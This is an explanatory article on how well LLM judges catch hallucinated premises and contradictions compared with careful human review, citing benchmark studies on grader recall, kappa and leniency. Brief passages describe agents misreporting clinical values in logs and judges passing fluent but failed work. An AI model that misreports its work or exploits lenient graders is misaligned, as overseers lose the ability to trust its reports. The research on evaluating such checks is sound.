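# Detecting hallucinated premises and contradictions in AI-written arguments: automated grading and human review

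## Hallucinated premises, internal contradictions and how outputs are graded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write policy memos, literature reviews, legal drafts and other texts that argue for a conclusion. Some of these arguments rely on a study that nobody carried out or a view that nobody holds, and some contain two claims that cannot both be true. People can find both kinds of error by reading slowly and looking things up, but models produce far more text than people can check this way, so developers use other programs for most of the checking.

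An automated grader is a program that reads a model's output and gives it a score, a verdict or a list of faults. An LLM judge is an automated grader that is itself a large language model and follows a written prompt. As Norman, Rivera and Hughes note in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), LLM judges have become the dominant way to evaluate language models, though researchers differ on whether these judges can replace a careful human reader.

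### Premises, validity and soundness

An argument supports a conclusion with premises, which are claims that serve as reasons. In an invented example, a town council asks a language model for advice on road safety, and the model writes a three-page memo recommending a lower speed limit. The main reason it gives, on the first page, is that a trial of the lower limit in the next town cut road deaths by 40%, but that town never ran a trial. On the third page, which discusses publicity, the model writes that the council would be a pioneer because no town in the region has tried the lower limit.

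The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if and only if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. One standard example starts from the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time machine, and concludes that every toaster is a time machine. This argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but unsound because the premises are false. An argument whose premises contradict each other is also valid by this definition, because its premises can never all be true together. For the same reason, it can never be sound.

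Validity is a property of deductive arguments, in which the premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion. Most memos argue inductively. *Part Five*, a textbook chapter on logic from University of Minnesota Libraries, explains that the premises of an inductive argument only make the conclusion probable. One town's trial, for example, cannot guarantee the same result in another. The same two tests still apply: how strongly the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, and whether they are true. The speed-limit memo does fairly well on the first test, since a 40% fall in deaths in the next town would be a decent reason to try the new limit, but it fails the second.

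A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Lower limits may well save lives in this town, so a grader that checks only whether the recommendation is sensible will pass the memo even though the trial it cites is invented.

### What the text can reveal and what it cannot

A hallucinated premise is a claim that an argument relies on and that is either invented or misstates the source or position it describes. The trial in the memo is entirely invented. If the next town had run a trial that cut deaths by 4%, a memo reporting 40% would also contain a hallucinated premise. So would a memo that claimed the council's engineer had given her support when she hadn't.

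Researchers have used "hallucination" in several incompatible ways. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual question answering might not, because it is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that the evaluator state three things in advance: what counts as true (a document, a database, the real world), how much of that the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown by that standard, and an output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false.

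The memo's claim about the trial is false when checked against the region's road-safety records. But if the council had supplied a briefing paper that wrongly described such a trial, and had asked for a memo based on that paper alone, the same sentence would be faithful to the briefing, and the mistake would be in the briefing.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly. It separates intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the material the model received, from extrinsic ones, which that material neither supports nor refutes and which do not match the model's training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The distinction helps developers who want to know where an error came from, but it matters less to the council, which needs to know whether the trial happened.

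An internal contradiction is two or more claims in the same output that cannot all be true. The definition rests on Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, under which the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of one subject at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The memo's two sentences are contraries. The sentence on page one is false because the next town ran no trial, and the sentence on page three is also false if a third town in the region has already lowered its limit. A reader who notices the conflict learns that at least one sentence is wrong, but not which one.

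Noticing the contradiction takes some interpretation. The two sentences conflict only if the next town is in the region and "it" on page three means the measure from page one. If the supposed trial covered only the streets around schools and page three was about a limit for the whole town, both sentences could be true.

The two faults call for different evidence. A reader can find the contradiction using only the three-page memo. But the model could have written the same memo whether or not the next town ran the trial, so no method that works from the text alone can give the right answer about the trial in both cases. A round figure without a citation may justify suspicion, but confirmation has to come from the town's records, a search, or facts that a judge model has retained from its training. If the trial was invented, deleting the contradictory sentence on page three would make the memo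 consistent, but its main premise would still be false.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting contradictions without outside sources. For each sentence in a model's text, the model writes a second sentence on the same point, and a language model then judges whether the two conflict. The 2023 version of ChatGPT contradicted itself in this way on 17.7% of its sentences. The team could not settle 35.2% of those contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so comparing the sentences exposed errors that a lookup would have left unresolved. In 63.1% of the contradictions, both sentences were false. These figures describe how a model varies from one attempt to the next. A finished memo contains only one attempt, so any contradiction in it is between its own sentences, which may be pages apart.

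### How a scoring pipeline works

LLM judges came into wide use in 2023, though researchers had tried the idea earlier. On 30 March 2023, a team released Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and used scores from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to support its claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team called this "a fun and non-scientific evaluation" in a footnote to the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). In June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

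A typical pipeline now runs as follows.

1. It takes in the output, here the memo, usually together with the request that produced it.
2. It places both inside a prompt, a fixed set of instructions that specifies the judge's task and the format of its answer.
3. The prompt contains a rubric, the written criteria for the score. Typical criteria, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), are correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following.
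4. The designers may add something to check against. A source is the material the output had to respect, such as a case file, a problem statement or a set of retrieved passages. A reference answer is a correct answer for comparison.
5. The judge generates its response, often a short explanation followed by a number, and a script extracts the number.
6. The script compares the number with a pass mark. The output then goes to a user, back to the model for another try, or into an average on a benchmark.

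Some automated graders use an entailment model instead of an LLM judge. An entailment model is a small model that decides only whether one statement follows from a given text, and a pipeline can run it on each claim in turn.

The design of each step affects which errors get through. Suppose the memo's rubric awards up to five points each for clarity, relevance, coherence and use of evidence, with a pass mark of 14 out of 20. The judge detects the contradiction between pages one and three and takes three points off for coherence. But it has no source to check the trial against, so it gives full marks for evidence. With full marks for clarity and relevance too, the memo scores 17 and passes.

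Zheng and colleagues' early experiments suggest how much the fourth step can matter. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt made it reason step by step first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged when given that problem alone, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. Twenty trials on a 2023 model don't establish the error rates of current judges, which are far stronger at mathematics. But a recommendation about speed limits has no reference answer, so the memo's designers would have to rely on a source.

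Even the script in step five loses information. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that the same models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. About 9.7% of the judgments had no usable label, because fields in the judge's structured answer were missing or did not match the feedback.

Many pipelines show the judge two outputs to compare instead of asking for a score. This pairwise method works well for ranking models, but it is a poor test of whether the judge finds errors, since a judge can correctly prefer the better of two memos when both cite trials that never took place. The 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported was on preferences.

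### What careful human review does differently

In careful human review, a qualified person reads the whole output, checks its premises against sources and checks its steps against each other. A reviewer of the memo might begin by listing what the recommendation depends on. The 40% figure comes first, so the reviewer looks for the trial in the next town's council minutes or the national accident statistics, finds nothing, and calls the traffic office. The search has no fixed end, so the reviewer has to decide when the lack of records is good enough evidence that no trial took place. On reaching the word "pioneer" on page three, the reviewer rereads page one to check whether the two pages contradict each other.

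An LLM judge can do part of this if its designers give it a search tool and instruct it in the prompt to use it. The larger difference may be that a reviewer can reject the memo because its central premise is false, no matter how clear the prose is.

Checking outputs by hand is slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling feedback from five of their models took 200 person-hours. The feedback comprised about 5,000 comments on 366 short programs, so each comment took a little over two minutes. Tracing the evidence behind a policy memo takes much longer.

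### Measuring what a grader misses

Researchers test a grader by running it on outputs that people have already labelled as flawed or sound, then comparing its results with the labels. Recall is the share of real errors that the grader finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real, and a reported error that isn't real is a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed outputs that the grader flags and the share of sound outputs that it doesn't flag. A grader that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

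Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose careful reviewers find flaws in 50 of 1,000 memos, and the grader flags 10 of those 50 and nothing else. Its verdicts match the reviewers' on those 10 memos and on all 950 sound ones, so agreement is 96%. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 20%. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of recall (20%) and specificity (100%), is 60%.

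The reviewers call 5% of memos flawed and the grader calls 1% flawed. By chance, they would agree on "flawed" in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of cases and on "sound" in 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.941. Observed agreement is 0.96, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941), or about 0.32.

Agreement is high here because sound memos are common and easy to agree on. It reveals almost nothing about the 40 flawed memos that passed. Two more hypothetical graders, given the same 1,000 memos, show this more clearly. One never flags anything, and the other catches 40 of the 50 flawed memos but raises 95 false alarms.

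| Grader | Agreement | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10 flawed memos, no false alarms | 96% | 20% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Flags nothing | 95% | 0% | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags 40 flawed memos, 95 false alarms | 89.5% | 80% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The grader that finds four-fifths of the errors has the lowest raw agreement, below even a grader that flags nothing. Agreement also depends on the share of memos that are flawed. If half of the 1,000 memos were flawed and the first grader still caught a fifth of them without false alarms, its agreement would drop from 96% to 60%, but its recall and balanced accuracy would not change.

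The same pattern appears in real data from a study by Jain and colleagues, in which human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of the comments invalid. Of the 453 invalid comments, 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, an error similar to a hallucinated premise. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, close to that of the invented grader above. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. The study covers one task and models released between 2023 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer judges or for prose arguments. Overall accuracy would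 still hide missed errors in any collection where errors are rare.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how the same effect can mislead a choice between two judges. Their test set held 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The first judge found 63 of the violations, with 133 false alarms, and the second found 47, with 69 false alarms. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). They prefer balanced accuracy because a weak judge makes the differences between models look smaller. The grader with 20% recall would flag 1% of memos from a model with 5% flawed memos and 2% from a model with 10%, so a real gap of five points would shrink to one.

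Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many of a grader's flags are wrong, which matters to anyone who has to act on them. The third grader in the table scores 0.85, yet seven of every ten memos it flags are fine, and someone has to read every flagged memo to find out which. Recall and precision together are more useful to that person than any single number.

Kappa corrects for chance, but Collot and colleagues object that it was designed to measure whether two raters are consistent with each other, not whether a judge is right. They also object that kappa, too, shifts with the share of flawed items. If half the memos were flawed, the first grader's kappa would fall from 0.32 to 0.20, although its behaviour had not changed. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) replaced kappa with a related statistic, Scott's pi, because of kappa's theoretical problems, but still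 found a correction for chance far more informative than raw agreement. In its tests on trivia questions, judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could give a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human one.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa persists in newer models. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including frontier models as of April 2026, on pairwise preferences from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. For every judge, raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33 points, probably in part because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters called a tie.

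Recall is the hardest of these quantities to measure because the errors a grader misses are in the outputs it passed. In the worked example, 990 memos pass and 40 of them are flawed, so a reviewer who spot-checks the passes must read about 25 memos, on average, to find one miss. Researchers often avoid this search by inserting known faults, called planted errors, into sound texts, so that they know in advance what the grader should find. The recall measured this way applies to natural errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

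## The case for keeping careful human review as the standard

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Defenders of human review argue that developers should instead measure how many bad outputs the judge passes, since its purpose is to stop them. They add that the bad outputs that pass tend to be the fluent and confident ones, which users are most likely to believe.

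In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of AI systems on questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the LLM judge on all 50 sampled decisions. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. If wrong answers are rare, those disagreements could include most of them.

The example of the 1,000 memos showed that high agreement can hide many missed errors. It is less clear that real judges pass most bad outputs, that they do so because the outputs are fluent, or that careful readers do better.

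### What a careful reader does

A careful reader begins by listing the premises, including unstated ones. The speed-limit memo cites the trial, but its argument also depends on the two towns having similar roads and on drivers obeying the new limit. A written list helps because a reader can't find a missing premise by looking for false sentences. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four other models looked for flaws in reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest type of error for all six models, and people had the same difficulty.

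Next, the reader traces each premise to a source and reads the source. Programs with search tools may stop too soon at this step. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested such programs on legal briefs. The best one, built on GPT-5, ran out of permitted steps in 29.5% of its attempts. It also found more than ten citation typos that people had left in the original briefs.

The reader then tests each inference by assuming the premises are true and asking how likely they make the conclusion. Suppose the next town did run a trial and deaths fell by 40%, from five to three. A change that small often happens by chance, so even an accurate figure would give the recommendation little support.

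Last, the reader compares claims that are far apart in the text. A memo with 60 claims contains 1,770 pairs, too many to check one by one, so the reader can group the claims by subject, such as everything about the next town, and look for conflicts within each group. Working through a list of separate claims probably also makes the reader less likely to be swayed by good prose, because the reader has checked the claims before forming a view of the whole memo.

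### Expert readers and LLM judges in 2024

An early comparison of expert readers with LLM judges comes from Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, collects errors that models made naturally and that people can identify without much dispute. It has three tasks:

- **Writing mathematics problems.** The model writes a word problem that meets a list of requirements, then solves it.
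- **Checking claims.** The model decides whether a supplied passage supports each part of a claim.
- **Spotting unanswerable questions.** The model answers factual questions but must reject any that contain a factual mistake. A model that answers such a question anyway has accepted a false premise.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, produced 900 responses. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled them for errors in about 90 hours, or six minutes per response, and a second annotator verified each label. About 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's contained an error. Twelve language models then judged whether each response contained an error.

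For a human baseline, experts judged 35 responses from each model on each task. Their F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 95.7 out of 100. The table gives recall on GPT-4's responses for the experts and for two of the strongest judges of the time.

| Task | Experts | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing mathematics problems | 81.8% | 59.5% | 35.9% |
| Checking claims | 95.5% | 11.9% | 38.6% |
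| Spotting unanswerable questions | 86.4% | 12.6% | 26.4% |

When these two judges did report an error, they were right 75% to 95% of the time. Across the twelve models, stronger judges had higher precision but lower recall. Llama 2 70B caught more than 75% of GPT-4's errors on every task, but largely because it flagged most responses. Kamoi and colleagues also tried majority votes and written evaluation steps, and neither improved detection.

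The comparison favours people in some ways. The team chose tasks that were hard for GPT-4 but needed only high-school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia, so that annotators could label them reliably. The automated judges worked from a prompt alone, without a search tool.

Later tests gave more mixed results. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, and had experts validate them or mark the errors. The experts outperformed the best models of the time on some combinations of task and dataset, but not all.

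*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that GPT-4o had high recall on financial documents but raised many false alarms. Reasoning before answering helped other models, raising the F1 of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 33.7% to 51.4% on errors of general knowledge. Even so, in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4, the best model working from a few examples, reached an F1 of only 43.8% at identifying the sentences with errors.

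### Errors that every judge passes

A panel of automated judges could replace the human reader if the judges missed different errors. A study by Jain and colleagues of feedback on student programs suggests that this works poorly because judges often miss the same errors. Most judges caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments, and about 26% got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, only about 4% would have got past all 14.

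Voting among the judges missed most of the invalid comments. A majority vote caught 19.2% of them. A rule that rejected a comment when any four judges objected caught 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones.

Jain and colleagues also developed a statistical correction that uses expert labels to estimate how lenient each judge is. With labelled feedback from five models, it estimated a sixth model's share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points. The correction is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't identify which comments are wrong, and experts still have to supply the labels.

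*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors when grading answers to health questions. When a cheaper, specialised grader gave a wrong verdict, three LLM judges repeated it 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

### Clinical answers that experts had failed

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested judges only on outputs that experts had already failed. They started with 40 reports of rare medical cases and prepared five versions of each, from the full report to one without most of the important clues. Two small models, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version and wrote out their reasoning.

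Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including the accuracy of the diagnosis, the comparison of alternative diagnoses and the clarity of the writing. The work took an estimated 1,000 hours. The team then collected the 142 answers that had scored 0.25 or lower on a criterion.

Four LLM judges graded these answers. Each received the full case, the experts' rubric, the complete answer and the correct diagnosis. The team defined the hallucination approval rate as the share of these failed answers that a judge gave a passing score of 0.75 or more.

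| Judge | Valid judgments | Failed answers passed | Hallucination approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |

In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned signs of this condition, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further down. The experts gave the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges gave it full marks.

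The approval rates are easy to misread because the 142 answers failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97% of the answers that experts had failed for their comparison of alternatives. The correct diagnosis gave it a way to check the conclusion but not the reasoning. That distinction matters for policy memos, where readers mostly need to check the reasoning. Llama passed 81% of the wrong diagnoses even though its prompt included the correct one.

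These judges were also small or old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the other three have about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The test set contained no sound answers, so the approval rates don't show whether the judges would have scored good answers higher. The rates do show that putting a correct answer in the prompt doesn't make a weak judge reliable, but they can't be used as error rates for the best judges of late 2026.

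### How lenient judges are

Other studies compared automated judges with people on a mix of good and bad outputs. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which asks models to explain cartoon captions. GPT-4o graded each explanation by checking whether it contained a required point, such as the double meaning of "weasel" in a caption about a politician. GPT-4o agreed with 92% of 300 expert judgments. It accepted 14.8% of the explanations that experts had rejected and rejected 6.5% of those they had accepted.

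Narad and colleagues concluded that HumorBench scores are an upper bound on how well models perform, but their own figures imply that GPT-4o's overall pass rate was slightly too low in this sample. Together, the three rates imply that about 246 explanations were adequate and 54 were not, so GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 16 and wrongly accepted about 8. It misjudged a larger share of the inadequate explanations than of the adequate ones, but its wrong rejections outnumbered its wrong acceptances because most explanations were adequate.

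A newer judge, GPT-5.4, gave higher correctness scores than people did in a November 2026 test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about exam deferrals. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people and GPT-5.4 score the chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. The average correctness score was 1.24 from the people and 1.44 from GPT-5.4, and agreement was low (kappa 0.14). Their average scores for whether the university's documents supported the answers were almost equal, at 1.63 and 1.67. GPT-5.4 was given the relevant passages, which may explain the closer match.

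The chatbot ran on a compressed version of a small model. When Farinas and colleagues used the full version through another provider, the average correctness score people gave rose to 1.43 and kappa rose to 0.46. GPT-5.4 therefore disagreed with people more about the weaker system, which a university might choose to save money. These estimates are rough because they are based on 43 questions.

An automated judge's leniency depends partly on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples shown to a judge that graded answers about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above on another, but it stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate when most were rejections.

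Some automated judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge of legal answers wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, often because they lacked detail, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. The human raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, so the judge's errors were easier to confirm than they would be for most arguments.

### Whether fluency is to blame

Some evidence supports the claim that persuasive writing earns undeserved passes. When *CLExEval* removed the most clues, GPT-4o-mini's average diagnosis score fell to 0.45 but its communication score was still 0.88, so clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for twelve biases, including preferences for longer, more assertive or more authoritative answers, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible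 to several.

Two experiments tested more directly whether an AI agent's own words mislead a judge, with conflicting results. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single errors in the logs of agents working with patient records. Six open-weight models judged each faulty log and its correct original separately. When the logs included the agent's reasoning, the judges became worse at detecting misreported clinical values. The gap between how often they flagged the faulty and correct versions shrank by 18 percentage points.

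Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly varied whether judges saw the final message in which a coding agent reported on its work. Seeing the message did not make judges significantly more likely to accept failed code. Fluency probably explains some false passes, but these results don't support treating it as the main cause.

### Do the findings apply to today's strongest judges?

The low recall in ReaLMistake comes from models that are now more than two years old, and some current judges do much better. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 graded AI agents that write tools for finding bugs in software. Its kappa with the majority of human annotators was 0.85, well above the levels in most of the earlier studies.

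That judge was still wrong more often on bad work than on good. In the 400 decisions about whether to accept an agent's work, people rejected 119 items, and Claude Opus 5 accepted 18 of them, or 15%. It rejected 5% of the items that people accepted. Catching 85% of bad work is a large improvement on the 25% that Jain and colleagues reported for most of their judges, although the tasks differ.

Li found much higher error rates among other recent judges. The judges read a software problem and a proposed code change, then decided whether the change would solve the problem. Li compared their decisions with the results of running the project's tests. Across 35 coding agents working on the same 250 problems, GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40% of the changes that failed, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted a median of 66%. GPT-6 Sol also wrongly rejected the most changes that passed,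 a median of 22%.

These judges could not run the code, and the tests are imperfect, so the figures may overstate how often a better-equipped judge would fail. But they do show that some current models still have low recall when judging only the finished product.

Automated graders also tend to miss more errors in work from stronger models. In ReaLMistake, GPT-4 caught between 55% and 87% of Llama 2's errors, depending on the task, but only 12% to 60% of its own. Li found that, on the same problems, judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the coding agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li's comparison is observational, so something other than the agents' ability could explain part of the gap.

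If the pattern holds for prose, better judges won't necessarily let fewer errors through, because the models they grade are improving too. That would strengthen the case for human review only if people were better than the judges at finding strong models' errors, and human reviewers also make mistakes. Li's study can't show whether people are better, because independent human reviewers haven't yet examined the code changes that fooled the judges.

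## The case for trusting automated graders

Most of the comparisons so far treat one set of human labels as the truth and count every disagreement with it as the judge's error. Defenders of automated grading object that experts often disagree about the same argument, so a second expert would also disagree with some of those labels. They propose testing whether the judge differs from an expert more than experts differ from each other. If it doesn't, paying another expert to do the judge's work would not improve accuracy.

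Experts can differ widely when they mark the same German law exam. Graders mark these exams from 0 to 18, and 4 is a pass. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks fell within one point of the exam's average.

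Defenders also point out that automated graders can score far more answers than people can. For BenGER, an LLM judge scored more than 13,500 answers from 12 language models, and people reviewed 15 of them. LLM judges are also improving quickly, so error rates measured on 2024 models may soon be out of date.

### Can a judge replace a reviewer?

BenGER is a benchmark for German legal reasoning. In its longer tasks, a student or a model receives the facts of a case and writes a full solution. The solution must identify the rule that might apply, define its requirements, apply them to the facts and state the result. Graders mark the whole text, so grading it is closer to grading an argument than grading most benchmarks is.

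The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the case, an expert's model solution and the solution to grade. Its rubric divided 100 points among ten criteria, including 20 for a correct result and 15 for applying the law to the facts, with a pass mark of 50. Its prompt included an instruction to accept defensible alternatives to the expert's solution.

To check the judge, Nagl and colleagues chose 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution with the judge's rubric, without knowing who had written it. They came from a group of five people at about the level of law students taking their first state exam. The expert who had created each case also graded its solutions.

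On the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Its pass and fail decisions agreed with theirs with a kappa of 0.60. The judge's score was typically 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average. Across all 45 solutions, the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' scores were 23.9 points apart on average. The 10.8 and 23.9 figures aren't directly comparable, because the gap between the extremes of three scores is always larger than their typical distance from the average.

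The team therefore relied on a formal procedure, the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025. It works as follows.

1. Pick one reviewer and collect the solutions that this reviewer graded.
2. For each solution, set the reviewer's score aside. Check whether the judge or the reviewer came closer to the scores of the other two reviewers.
3. Calculate the share of solutions on which the judge was at least as close, and the share on which the reviewer was.
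4. Test whether the reviewer's share is less than 0.15 above the judge's. If the data show this with enough statistical confidence, the judge beats that reviewer. The margin of 0.15 allows for the judge's lower cost, so a judge can win even if it is slightly worse.
5. Repeat the comparison for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The share of reviewers that the judge beats is its winning rate, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

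One reviewer had graded 19 of the human-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini's grades were at least as close as this reviewer's to the other two reviewers' grades on 68% of them, and the reviewer's were at least as close as GPT-5.4-mini's on 32%, so GPT-5.4-mini won. It also did better than a reviewer who had graded 14 solutions, by 57% to 43%, but the evidence was too weak to count as a win. GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same winning rate. The other four AI judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat at most two reviewers and failed.

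These passes are fragile. With five reviewers, losing one more comparison would have lowered the winning rate to 0.40, which is too low to pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 solutions per reviewer, but BenGER's reviewers had at most 21. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction.

The test also becomes easier to pass as reviewers agree less. If their scores were mostly random, a judge that gave every solution the same middling score would usually come closer to the other two reviewers than the left-out reviewer would. GPT-5.4-mini did better than that, since its scores correlated with the reviewers' scores and identical scores can't. Still, a pass shows only that a judge is about as good as the available reviewers, who may miss errors.

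### When a language model wrote the solution

The judge did worse on the 15 solutions written by language models, the kind of text developers most often need to grade. Its correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.64 and its kappa was 0.40. On the criterion for a correct result, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62, and it fell by at least as much on spotting legal issues and on legal knowledge. The judge's winning rate against the blind reviewers was zero.

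Nagl and colleagues also ran the test with the case creator's score as the only reference. The judge passed on the human-written solutions, again with a winning rate of 0.60, but its winning rate on the model-written solutions was again zero.

Small samples may partly explain why all six judges failed, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions. On one reviewer's nine solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to the other reviewers seven times and the reviewer was closer twice, yet this did not count as a win. The data suggest a real decline on model-written work for GPT-5.4-mini but not for Opus 4.7. Averaged over the five reviewers, the share of solutions on which GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close to the other reviewers as the reviewer was fell from 62% on human work to 41% on model work. The same average for Opus 4.7 rose from 54% to 64%.

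Some judges also scored model-written solutions too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 18 points above the reviewers' average, enough to turn a clear fail into a pass, but scored human-written solutions only 7 points above it. Scores from GPT-5.4-mini and Opus 4.7 were within about two points of the reviewers' average on both kinds of solution.

These differences matter less to a developer who only wants to know which model is best. When the other five judges each re-scored the 12 models' solutions, their rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. A judge that is too generous to every model can still rank them correctly, but it will let more bad outputs through to users.

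### How quickly judges are improving

Research in the same field suggests that automated graders are improving fast. In an earlier test on German criminal-law exams, grades from two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, had correlations of at most about 0.06 with human grades, and the team concluded that the task was too complex for language models. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer models on the same exams and on an added set of public-law exams.

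They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error. The models graded each exam under four conditions, from a minimal prompt to one with task instructions, a rubric and a model solution. The table shows these two extremes for four OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

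| Model | Criminal law, minimal prompt | Criminal law, rubric and solution | Public law, minimal prompt | Public law, rubric and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

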